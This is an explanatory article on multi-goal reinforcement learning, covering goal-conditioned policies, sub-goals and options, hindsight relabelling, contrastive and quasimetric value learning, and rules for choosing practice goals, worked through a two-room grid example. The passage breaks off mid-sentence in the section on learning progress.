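# Multi-goal reinforcement learning and the selection of sub-goals: what it means for an agent to choose what to pursue

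## Goals, sub-goals and what choosing means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent is usually a program, and sometimes a robot that a program controls. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In the simplest case, the agent has one task, such as winning at chess, and one source of reward. Multi-goal reinforcement learning trains a single agent to reach any of many goals, so that an engineer, a user or another part of the same program can specify a goal and the agent will pursue it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993.

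An agent of this kind has to be able to reach whatever goal it receives, and when the goal is far away it also has to pick intermediate goals, or sub-goals, that lead there. These are separate problems, so a robot may walk reliably to any spot someone names and still have no way to work out which spot to walk to next.

### Two rooms and a doorway

In this example, an agent moves between two rooms on a grid of square cells. The left room covers x from −5 to −1, the right room covers x from 1 to 5, and both run from y = −3 to y = 3. A wall fills the column x = 0 except for a doorway at (0,0). The agent starts at (−4,2), the goal is (2,3), and each move of one cell up, down, left or right gives a reward of −1. The shortest route takes 11 steps, 6 to the doorway and 5 from there to the goal.

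In the standard vocabulary, a state is a situation the agent can be in, here one of the floor's 71 cells. An action is one of the four moves. The reward is −1 for every step until the agent arrives. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The result of a move depends only on the current cell and the move, not on how the agent got there. Researchers call a problem with this property a Markov decision process.

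A value function estimates the total future reward from a state. Many problems also use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward by a further factor of γ for each step of delay. The two-room problem ends on arrival and can do without one, so the value of a cell under the best policy is simply minus the number of steps left. Those values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

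$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[-1 + V^*(s')\right]$$

Here s′ is the cell that action a leads to, and the goal has value 0. The doorway has value −5, so the cell just to its left has value −1 + (−5) = −6. Working backwards in the same way gives the start a value of −11.

Values can differ sharply from distances on a map. The cell (−1,3) is three cells from the goal in a straight line, but the wall is in between, so the agent needs nine steps. An agent that always moved to reduce the straight-line distance would walk into that corner and stay there. Much of the difficulty of reaching distant goals arises because the obvious measure of progress is wrong where a detour is necessary.

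### The goal as an input

A policy trained only for (2,3) is of little use if the goal moves to (−5,−3), because the value of nearly every cell changes. Training a separate policy for each goal would take 71 policies on this small floor and far too many for a robot arm. The usual remedy is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an extra input, so π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, g) and the value function becomes V(s, g). At the cell (−1,0), such a policy steps right when g is (2,3) and left or down when g is (−5,−3). One network covers every pair of cell and goal, and experience with one goal can improve behaviour towards others. One way to do this is hindsight relabelling, which means training on a past attempt as if the place it reached had been its goal.

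Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact representation, which the network receives as g, together with a function that measures whether (or how nearly) the agent has achieved the goal. For the two rooms, the representation is the pair of coordinates and the function is a test for arrival. The representation can also be a picture of the desired scene or a sentence such as "grow any blue object". Many different states then satisfy the goal, and the test for success becomes much harder to write.

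A goal is therefore a condition on the world, while a reward is a stream of numbers used in training to bring that condition about. An engineer can use different rewards for the same goal. Instead of a reward of −1 per step, the engineer could give 0 until the agent arrives and then 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. An 11-step route then earns about 0.35 and a 13-step route about 0.28, so the shorter route still earns more. Researchers call a reward sparse when it shows only whether the agent has reached the goal. Sparse rewards are easy to specify but hard to learn from, because an agent that never happens to reach (2,3) receives only zeros.

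### Sub-goals and options

A sub-goal is a goal that the agent pursues because reaching it helps to reach a further goal. The doorway is the natural candidate here. The environment gives a reward of −1 for stepping into it, as for any other step, so training the agent to go there requires a second, internal reward. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this the option reward in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of agents that act on several timescales, and distinguish it from the environment's reward.

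The word "option" comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a course of action that lasts several steps. It has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option may start where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. In the two rooms, a "go to the doorway" option could start in any cell of the left room, follow a shortest path, and stop with probability 1 at (0,0). An agent with options picks among them much as it would pick among single moves.

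An experiment in the same paper shows both the gain and its limit. Sutton and colleagues built a grid of four rooms joined by hallways and supplied eight ready-made options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. A planner computed the value of every cell by repeated sweeps over the grid. With single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal one cell per sweep. With the hallway options and the goal in a hallway, every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well, because the hallway options stop only at hallways. Values took two sweeps to spread from the goal to the nearest hallway, then spread room by room, and were close to correct everywhere by the fourth sweep.

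The researchers also trained options by assigning a value of 1 to stopping in the target hallway and 0 to stopping anywhere else outside the room. But they chose the sub-goals themselves and explicitly set aside the question of where sub-goals come from.

Suppose the agent on the two-room floor can already walk to any cell by the shortest path. The question is then which cell it should head for first. If it goes through a sub-goal w, the total number of steps is the number from the start to w plus the number from w to the goal.

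| Sub-goal | Steps to it | Steps from it to (2,3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the doorway | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| (−2,1) | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| (−1,3) | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| (−5,−3) | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The sum rules out the bad choices but does not single out the doorway, since all 19 cells that lie between start and goal on some shortest route, including (−2,1), do equally well. The doorway and its immediate neighbours, (−1,0) and (1,0), stand out because every route from a cell on the left to a cell on the right crosses them, including all 40 shortest routes from (−4,2) to (2,3). An agent that learns to reach the doorway can reuse the skill for all 35 goals in the far room, whereas the skill of reaching (−2,1) is of little use. So a method for selecting sub-goals needs some criterion besides route length, such as how often the sub-goal will be useful or how reliably the agent can reach it.

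### How goals combine

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat the goal input as a representation and ask what it means and what it can express, whereas engineers treat it as a convenient vector to feed into a network. On their account, goals have two key properties: they control rational behaviour, and they combine with each other and with knowledge of the world. Someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the starting line. If the runner also wants to avoid injury, they still train but build up distance gradually, and if they then learn that stretching prevents injury, they add it to their routine.

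The two properties are harder to combine than they might seem, as their example of a rat shows. Goal A is to get a big cheese and a small blue one, and goal B is to get the same big cheese and a small pink one. The best path for each goal bends to a different side to collect the small cheese on the way. If the two paths are averaged, the bends cancel, so the rat walks straight to the big cheese and gets neither small one. The best path for the combined goal of getting all three cheeses is longer and resembles neither original path.

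Suppose the rat is at (1,0) in the right-hand room, the big cheese is at (5,0), and the small ones are at (3,3) and (3,−3). Either goal alone takes 10 steps. The average of two mirror-image paths runs along y = 0 and misses both small cheeses, while the best path for the combined goal takes 16 steps. The agent therefore has to combine the goals first and then work out the behaviour. This restricts goal-conditioned policies in practice. Blending a policy's outputs for two goals will not generally serve both, and if its goal input can hold only a single cell, it cannot represent the combined goal at all.

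To sort out such cases, Abel and Ho borrow the distinction in linguistics between syntax, which is the form of an expression and the rules for building it, and semantics, which is what the expression means. They argue that reward in reinforcement learning is syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and raising the penalty per step in the two rooms from 1 to 2 changes every value but none of the agent's decisions. The meaning lies in the preferences over policies that the rewards induce, so two reward functions that rank all policies the same way express the same goal.

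When an engineer writes a sub-goal into the main reward, it can replace the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 3 each time it enters the doorway. Stepping out and back in loses 2 and gains 3, so the best policy is to repeat this forever and never reach (2,3). In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to add such bonuses. Each cell is given a number Φ, called a potential, and the agent receives an extra reward of Φ(new cell) − Φ(old cell) at each step. Stepping back out of the doorway then cancels the bonus for entering it. Along any route from start to goal, the extra rewards add up to Φ(goal) − Φ(start), which is the same for every route, so their ranking stays the same. In Abel and Ho's version, a runner who enjoys beating yesterday's time must also dislike falling behind it, or the best plan is to slow down and speed up indefinitely.

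Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of some reward signal. But *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that in some environments there are sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step and not on earlier history, can rank above all other policies. One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal, so a reward that makes always-left and always-up optimal also makes it optimal to go left in one cell and up in the next. Abel and Ho list several notations that can express goals Markov rewards cannot, including temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to the order of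 events.

### Three things that "the agent chooses its goal" can mean

Sometimes the phrase describes a component of the program that outputs a goal, which then steers behaviour. In the two rooms, a high-level policy (the part of an agent that picks sub-goals) might output (0,0), and a low-level policy would then walk there. We can test a claim of this kind fairly easily by overwriting the output with (−5,−3) and seeing whether the agent turns round. But Klissarov and colleagues point out that a hierarchy of behaviour can be implicit in the parameters of a single network, with no explicit options or goals. This test can't be used on such an agent, because it has no goal output to overwrite.

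At other times the phrase means that an observer finds the agent's behaviour favours one target over another. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition of this type by MacDermott and colleagues, in which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that it is well predicted by the hypothesis that the agent is optimising for that goal. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing how the agent works internally. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese counts as seeking cheese, unlike one that wanders at random.

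Inferring a goal from behaviour requires informative behaviour, and a single walk can reveal little. An agent that goes from (−4,2) to the doorway at (0,0) in six steps has behaved optimally for 36 different goals, the doorway and every cell of the right room. Walking through the doorway also doesn't show that it was a sub-goal, since a policy with no sub-goals would have to go the same way. An observer who can change the environment learns more. Abel and Ho recount that animal psychologists move the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops running to the old place, they take that as evidence of a goal, and if it keeps running there, they take that as evidence of a habit. The analogous test is to move the agent's goal into the left room and see whether the agent still heads for the doorway. In principle such experiments can identify an agent's goal, but *A Behavioural and Representational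 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that this assumes an observer who sees everything and can design new environments at will, and an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that even this would settle the matter. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each description can be split into finer ones. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, so it cannot be objective. That conclusion seems too strong. If two descriptions predict different behaviour in some situation, an experiment can in principle distinguish them. But they seem right about the choice of descriptions, since the observer, not the experiment, has to determine which ones are worth comparing.

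The third use of the phrase concerns where the candidate goals come from. In standard multi-goal training, engineers fix the goals and the reward for each in advance. Colas and colleagues use the term autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that invent the goals they choose from. In the two rooms, such an agent would start without a list of cells, perhaps with only camera images. It would have to learn its own way of describing places, its own test for having reached one, and a rule for choosing which of the places it can describe to try next.

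In practice, Colas and colleagues apply the term more loosely, to any design in which the agent selects its own goals, even from a list that engineers wrote. Whether a system fits this looser usage depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57, a system that plays Atari games, is an example. At the start of each episode, it selects a parameter that sets the balance between the game's reward and an internal reward for exploring. Its developers presented this as a way of adjusting the reward from outside the agent and did not mention goals. Colas and colleagues count the selecting mechanism as part of the agent and the parameter as a goal, so they interpret the same system as choosing its own goals.

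## Training one agent to reach many goals

At the start of each attempt, which researchers call an episode, the training program draws a goal g from a probability distribution p_g that the engineers have fixed, and the goal stays the same until the attempt ends. Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as an expected return over that distribution:

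$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\,g\sim p_g,\;a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,g),\;s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,g)\right]$$

Here T gives the probability of each next state, and r is the reward for an action when the goal is g. To estimate J, one could draw many goals, let the policy attempt each one, sum the discounted rewards from each attempt and average the totals.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms always starts at (−4,2), and the program draws goals evenly from all 71 cells. The shortest routes to those cells add up to 510 steps, so without discounting, the best possible J is −510/71, or about −7.2. Since J is an average, a policy can improve it while getting worse at particular goals. Goals that the program never draws don't affect J, so if the program drew only from the left room, the objective would not reward learning to use the doorway.

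### One value function for every goal

The agent needs a value estimate V(s, g) for every pair of state and goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed using a single network to produce all of these estimates. For the two rooms, the estimates would fill a table with 71 rows for states and 71 columns for goals. Training covers only some of the entries, so the network can get the others right only if the table has some regularity that it can learn.

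For a cell in the left room and a goal in the right room, the value is the negative of the number of steps from the cell to the doorway plus the number from the doorway to the goal. The table holds 35 × 35 = 1,225 values for such pairs, but 70 numbers, one for each cell, determine them all. If an agent can already reach (2,3) from everywhere in the left room, it needs only one new number, the distance from the doorway to (3,3), to get correct values for (3,3) from all 35 cells.

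Schaul and colleagues used this kind of structure directly. They approximated the table by giving each state and each goal a short list of numbers, called an embedding, so that the dot product of the two lists gives the value. In our example, the start could have the embedding (−6, 1) and the goal (2,3) the embedding (1, −5), whose dot product is −11. They then trained one network to compute a state's embedding from a description of the state, and another to do the same for goals. An unpractised goal has an empty column in the table, so the table can't provide its embedding, but the goal network can compute one from the goal's description.

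Schaul and colleagues tested their network on a grid world with deadly lava. After training on a random half of the goals, with embeddings of seven numbers, the network was also useful for the other half. Generalising to a new region was much harder. In a four-room maze, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The policy scored 24%, on a scale where random moves score 0% and optimal behaviour scores 100%. Even that score depended on the network having seen the fourth room's cells as states, though never as goals.

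In these tests the researchers supplied the correct values for the training pairs. An agent normally has to build its estimates from its own earlier ones, using the Bellman equation, and the researchers found that learning this way tends to be unstable when the network also has to generalise over goals.

### Learning from failed attempts

A sparse reward makes learning harder still. Suppose the reward is −1 for every step that does not end at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.98. An agent that has never reached any goal has only received −1, so its estimates of return fall towards −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50 for every action in every state, which gives the policy no basis for choosing one action over another.

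*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. An action flips one bit, and the goal is a random target pattern. A standard algorithm learned the task only up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 patterns. Exploration bonuses would not make it succeed on longer rows, because there are too many patterns to visit. With hindsight relabelling, the same algorithm learned the task with 50 bits.

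The method works as follows:

1. The program draws a starting state and a goal, and the agent attempts the goal, with some random variation in its moves.
2. The program computes the reward for each step under the original goal and stores the step in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. It picks one or more extra goals from the states that the attempt actually reached, recomputes the rewards for those goals, and stores these relabelled copies as well.
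4. It draws random batches of stored steps, both original and relabelled, and uses them to update the value function and the policy.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms is trying to reach (2,3), but after four steps the attempt ends in the corner at (−1,3). In the simplest version of the method, the extra goal is the place where the attempt ended.

| Step | Reward if the goal is (2,3) | Reward if the goal is (−1,3) |
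|---|---|---|
| (−4,2) to (−3,2) | −1 | −1 |
| (−3,2) to (−2,2) | −1 | −1 |
| (−2,2) to (−1,2) | −1 | −1 |
| (−1,2) to (−1,3) | −1 | 0 |

The last step earns 0 because Andrychowicz and colleagues score a step by the state it leads to. Under the previous section's convention, it would earn −1, which would lower the value of every cell except the goal by 1 but wouldn't change the agent's decisions.

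The rewards in the left-hand column don't show which moves are good. From the right-hand column, the agent can learn that moving up from (−1,2) reaches (−1,3), and repeated updates carry this information back along the path until the start has a value of −3 for that goal. Relabelling is valid here because the goal affects which moves the agent makes but not what those moves do. Since the agent wasn't heading for the corner, relabelling requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from steps that a different policy produced.

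The agent can't learn how to reach (2,3) from any of this. But as it gets better at reaching cells on the left, some of its attempts will stray through the doorway, and cells on the right will then appear as relabelled goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum, in which the goals shift from those that even random behaviour reaches to harder ones.

Hindsight Experience Replay tested relabelling on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The standard algorithm learned none of the tasks, while the same algorithm with relabelling solved all three almost perfectly. The choice of extra goals mattered most for sliding. Only goals from later in the same attempt, with four or eight extra copies of each step, came close to solving it. Goals drawn at random from all of training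 worked worst. The agent also learned faster when trained on many goals than on one, even when only that one goal mattered.

The researchers then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot. It succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with small random errors in the observed positions.

An alternative is to reward progress towards the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the distance between object and target, and the arm learned none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. Sometimes it learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction lowered its reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a distance-based reward can also trap an agent in the corner at (−1,3), because the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, and the reward penalises it for doing so.

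### The 2018 robotics suite

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) turned tasks of this kind into a public benchmark, with simulations of the Fetch robot arm and the 24-joint Shadow hand.

| Robot and task | What the goal specifies | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: reach, push, slide, pick and place | Position of the gripper or object | 5 cm |
| Hand: reach | Positions of five fingertips | 1 cm on average |
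| Hand: turn a block or an egg | Rotation, and in some versions position | 0.1 radians (about 6°) and 1 cm |
| Hand: turn a pen | Rotation, ignoring spin about the pen's own axis, and in some versions position | 0.1 radians and 5 cm |

The researchers tested a standard algorithm with and without relabelling, and with either a sparse reward or a dense one based on distance. They ran each of the four combinations five times. All four learned to move the arm's gripper to a target, but this task is so easy that even partly broken programs sometimes learned it. On the other arm tasks and on the hand tasks, relabelling with a sparse reward did best. Without relabelling, the algorithm often learned nothing on the hand tasks. No combination fully solved the pen task, in which the pen tends to fall or get stuck between the fingers.

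Dense rewards worked with relabelling this time, unlike in 2017, but less well than sparse ones. Plappert and colleagues suggest that the value function is easier to learn with sparse rewards, since it has to separate only success from failure. They also suspect that dense rewards push the agent towards the goal too directly, when it might do better by first getting a proper grip on the object.

### Values from contrast and from distance

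Hindsight relabelling still needs a reward function, and so a test for arrival. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, did without one by turning value learning into a classification problem. They showed a network a state, an action and a second state, and trained it to tell whether the second state came later in the same attempt or from a random point in the data. Short delays between the two states were likelier than long ones, with probabilities that shrank by a factor of γ per step. The ideal classifier then outputs

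$$f^*(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where p(g | s, a) is the probability that g turns up after action a in state s, and p(g) is how often g turns up overall. Suppose (2,3) makes up 2% of all the later states in the data, but 8% of those that follow a step right from (−1,0) and 1% of those that follow a step left. The outputs are log 4 ≈ 1.4 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.7, so the agent steps right. The researchers proved that, apart from the division by p(g), which is the same for every action, the probability inside the logarithm is a value function for a reward that pays for reaching the goal and staying there.

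The estimate can be wrong because the data mix attempts at many different goals. If the agent usually turned back at the doorway because it was practising goals on the left, (2,3) would rarely follow a step right, and the estimate would be too low for a policy heading for (2,3). To prove that their method converges, Eysenbach and colleagues had to add a step that discards some of the training examples. They note that most earlier relabelling methods had no convergence guarantee, or had one only under restrictive assumptions.

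Another approach treats values as distances. The smallest number of steps d(s, g) from one state to another obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g)$$

because a trip through w can't be shorter than the best route. Unlike distance on a map, d can differ by direction. If the doorway let the agent through only from left to right, (2,3) would be 11 steps from the start, but the start would be out of reach from (2,3). Mathematicians call a one-way distance of this kind a quasimetric.

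*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) introduced a method that builds the inequality into the network. Training pushes states as far apart as possible while keeping each observed step at a fixed length. The two rooms can be pictured as a net in which a link of length 1 joins each pair of neighbouring cells. If the net is pulled at (−4,2) and (2,3), it goes taut when the two points are 11 links apart, which is the correct distance. The data have to cover the floor, because if no attempt went through the doorway, no link joins the rooms and training pushes them apart without limit.

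The method in *NFTR* (2026) needs distance estimates that satisfy the triangle inequality, but they don't have to be accurate. The inequality guarantees that the estimated detour through a sub-goal w, d(s,w) + d(w,g) − d(s,g), is never negative, even in an untrained network. In the two rooms, the true detour is 0 through the doorway and 2 through (−1,3).

### Deeper networks

For years, reinforcement learning mostly used networks of two to five layers, while language and image models had hundreds. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) showed that contrastive goal-reaching can benefit from much deeper networks. The paper measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Going from 4 to 64 layers raised that number from 13 to 649 for a simulated humanoid in the open, and from 61 to 441 for a four-legged "ant" in a large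 maze. In the hardest humanoid maze, it rose only from almost nothing to 59.

Performance often improved sharply once the network reached a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked. With 256, it learned to vault over a wall in its way.

The learned values help explain the gains. In a maze where the ant first had to move away from its goal, the 4-layer network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. This is the same mistake that leads an agent into the corner at (−1,3). The 64-layer network's values followed the corridor. Wang and colleagues also trained ants on goals at most 3 units away and tested them on goals up to 6 units away around a wall. With 4 layers the ant reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while with 64 it sometimes reached the farthest.

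Depth alone isn't enough, however. To separate its effects on exploration and learning, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored poorly. Adding layers also didn't help the standard algorithms they tried, including two with hindsight relabelling. On fixed datasets, where the agent can't gather new experience, performance dropped sharply in two of three environments. Results with quasimetric networks were mixed. Training on one humanoid maze also took much longer with more layers, rising from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024.

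A more recent method does better over long distances. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Their network estimates the probability distribution of T, the number of steps before the one that reaches the goal. With a reward of −1 for each step that does not reach it, the value of taking action a in state s is

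$$Q(s,a,g)=-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(T>t)$$

since the agent pays at step t only if it has not arrived by then. Failed attempts are useful even without relabelling. The four-step walk into the corner shows that (2,3) takes more than four steps to reach that way, just as a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends tells the researchers something about survival times.

With 32 layers, this method clearly outperformed 64-layer contrastive learning in 7 of 12 environments. The researchers also enlarged a maze to four times its usual size and retrained both methods. The new method succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the contrastive one. Neither agent has a separate component for picking sub-goals, so, at least in simulation, flat policies can now cover distances that once seemed to require one.

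### What counts as a goal, and as reaching it

All these methods depend on decisions that engineers make before training, such as which features of the world a goal specifies. In the arm tasks, the goal specifies the position of the box but not that of the arm. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) lets any complete observation serve as a goal, so that the method can be used in any environment without such choices. In one task, a car has to reach the top of a hill at any speed. Because an observation includes both position and speed, the agent could only aim to reach the top at one particular speed, which ruled out many good ways of doing the task.

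The test for arrival matters just as much. It usually checks whether the agent or object is within some distance ε of the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues allowed 7 cm for pushing and 20 cm for sliding, and counted a success only if the object was there at the end of the attempt. Other researchers count any moment within range, so an agent can succeed without staying at the goal. In the first version of their method, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues rewarded only a fast arrival, and a humanoid with a 32-layer network reached its target in 100% of attempts. It lunged at the target at full speed and then fell over, so it spent almost no time there. When they changed the training to require the humanoid to match the goal for 32 steps in a row, it slowed down as it approached and stayed for nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance and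 whether the agent had to stay.

Some goals are impossible. If the program drew goals from the whole rectangle around the two rooms, 6 of the 77 cells would be wall. Åström and colleagues had this problem in a grid world with a cliff, where 10 of the 48 cells send the agent back to the start. The average success rate levelled off at about 80%, close to the maximum of 38/48. Relabelled goals are always possible, because the agent has just reached them, but they can still be useless. In Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues' experiments with a hard pushing task, the arm rarely touched the cube. When it didn't touch the cube, the relabelled goal was the cube's current position, which the agent "reaches" whatever it does.

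Relabelling can also mislead an agent when chance affects the outcome. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the attempt. After relabelling, the action always appears to succeed, because the goal is changed to wherever the agent landed. Suppose the two rooms had such an action, with all 71 cells equally likely as goals and as landing places, and the program stored one relabelled copy of each step. About half the stored uses of the action with (2,3) as the goal would be relabelled copies, which always succeed. The action would therefore seem to reach (2,3) about 51% of the time, when its true chance is 1 in 71, or 1.4%. Plappert and colleagues had not seen this cause trouble in practice. They suggest that reweighting the data could remove the bias, but expect that this would make learning too noisy.

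Åström and colleagues used relabelling in a frozen lake environment, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The average success rate over all goals soon settled, but success on individual goals swung widely throughout training. They saw similar swings in the hill-climbing task, which has no randomness, so the lake's randomness can't fully explain them. They suspect that the agent forgets some goals while it practises others.

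## Deciding which goals to practise

A training program that draws practice goals at random spends much of its time on goals from which the agent learns little. Suppose it draws evenly from all 77 cells of the rectangle around the two rooms, and the agent has mastered the left room but has never gone through the doorway. Six cells are wall, 35 are in the right room, too far away for now, and 35 are in the left room, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The remaining cell, the doorway, is the only one worth practising. Hindsight relabelling is of limited help because the agent already knows how to reach the places where its failed attempts end.

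Random goal selection wastes more practice on unreachable goals as the number of dimensions grows, and the waste grows quickly. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated point that could move only within a narrow strip. The strip made up 20% of the goal space in two dimensions and about 1 part in 4,300 in six. Practice on random goals worked worse as the dimensions increased, and it also did very poorly with a four-legged ant in a U-shaped maze.

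Ideally, the program would pick the goals that improve the agent most in the long run, but nobody can measure that in advance. In their survey, Colas and colleagues therefore treat selection rules as short-term stand-ins for that improvement. Each rule uses a quantity that can be measured now, such as a success rate or a count of visits, and chooses goals poorly when that quantity no longer reflects what the agent can learn.

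### Goals of middling difficulty

Florensa and colleagues had the agent practise goals that it reached sometimes but not always. If π is the current policy, the set of suitable goals is

$$\{\,g : 0.1 \le \Pr(\text{success}\mid \pi, g) \le 0.9\,\}$$

With a sparse reward, an agent can't learn from a goal it never reaches or improve on one it always reaches. When the researchers chose goals by the agent's success rate, they got about the same results with any lower limit up to 0.25 and any upper limit from 0.75.

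Success rates exist only for goals the agent has already tried, so the researchers trained two networks to propose new ones. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into goals. The other learns to identify goals whose success rates fall in the right band, and the generator learns to produce goals that the other network classifies as in that band. In each round, two thirds of the practice goals came from the generator and one third from a store of old goals, to keep the agent from forgetting them. The first goals were places the untrained agent had happened to reach.

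Only about 20% of the generated goals fell in the right band, but the ant still learned almost as fast as it did with a far more resource-intensive procedure that drew goals at random and kept only the suitable ones. The generated goals moved along the corridor as the ant improved. In a separate maze with several branches, a simulated point went from reaching 1.4% of goals to 98% after 100 rounds.

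Florensa and colleagues state that their method assumes that if the agent can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. This assumption can fail when chance affects the outcome. If the floor were so slippery that even the best policy reached (−5,−3) only half the time, the goal would stay in the band forever, and the agent would keep practising it even with nothing left to learn.

Åström and colleagues ran into this problem on their frozen lake. They divided the goals into cells and gave each cell the weight

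$$w = \frac{1}{\left(|p - p_{\text{target}}| + 0.01\right)^n}$$

where p is the success rate in that cell. With a target of 0.5 and n = 1, a goal that succeeds half the time has a weight of 100, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.4. On the lake, the best achievable success rate for some goals was close to the target, so the program kept selecting them after the agent had learned the best policy for them. This rule did worse there than random selection.

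The band is still in use, though measuring difficulty is more complicated when an agent adapts as it goes. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains agents that have several episodes to work out an unfamiliar environment. It defines difficulty as one minus the success rate over the last few episodes, and ignores the earlier ones because the agent needs them to explore.

### Rarely reached goals

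Another approach is to look at where the agent has been. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to spread the agent's experience as widely as possible. Let p(g) be the share of all past steps that the agent spent at g. The entropy of its experience,

$$H = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$$

is highest when it has visited every place equally often. The researchers proved that if the agent always reaches the goal it sets and already has plenty of experience, the choice that raises H fastest is the goal with the lowest p(g).

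The MEGA method draws 100 candidates from the goals the agent has reached before. It discards those with low estimated values, using a cutoff that depends on how often the agent has recently reached its goals, and picks the least visited of the rest. Once the agent reaches that goal, it acts more randomly than usual, so it often reaches places just beyond it.

MEGA solved a point maze almost 100 times faster than the best earlier method, which had needed about 7.5 million steps. In an ant maze it was roughly 10 times faster than the previous best. The researchers also tried a version of the middling-difficulty rule, which worked about as well as MEGA in the ant maze, probably because that maze is a single corridor with only one direction to explore. In the point maze, which has branches, an agent using this rule went deep into some of them and neglected easier goals that would have opened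 up new paths.

But a rarely visited place may be useless. If the agent in the two rooms has been to the doorway three times and to the far corner at (−5,−3) twice, MEGA selects the corner. This wastes little time on a floor of 71 cells, but some spaces are unbounded. When a robot arm had to stack two blocks on an open table, its performance began to deteriorate after about 5 million steps because it had started to pursue hard goals off the table. Pitis and colleagues note that an agent with no other constraint on its goals might set unsafe ones.

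Their remedy was to bring in the real task gradually. A variant called OMEGA practises the goals that the engineers care about with probability

$$\frac{1}{\max(D_{\mathrm{KL}}-3,\;1)}$$

where D_KL measures how badly the agent's experience covers those goals. It is infinite if the agent has never reached some of them, so at first the probability is 0. At a value of 7 the probability is 1/4, and at 4 or below it is 1. In the stacking task, this shift kept performance stable.

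Novelty also depends on how engineers describe the goals. An agent that seeks surprise in everything it observes can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because every frame is new. MEGA avoids this because its goals contain only a few meaningful quantities, such as the positions of the blocks. If the engineers included the television's pixels in the goal, the agent would never run out of rarely seen goals.

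### Learning progress

Neither a success rate nor a count of visits shows whether practice is working. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, selected goals by how fast the agent's success rate was changing. Their simulated arm had four types of goal: reach a point, push a cube, pick up and place a cube, and stack one cube on another. In about 10% of episodes, the agent tested itself on a random type without exploratory noise. Its competence C at a type of goal was its success rate over the last l tests, and its learning progress was

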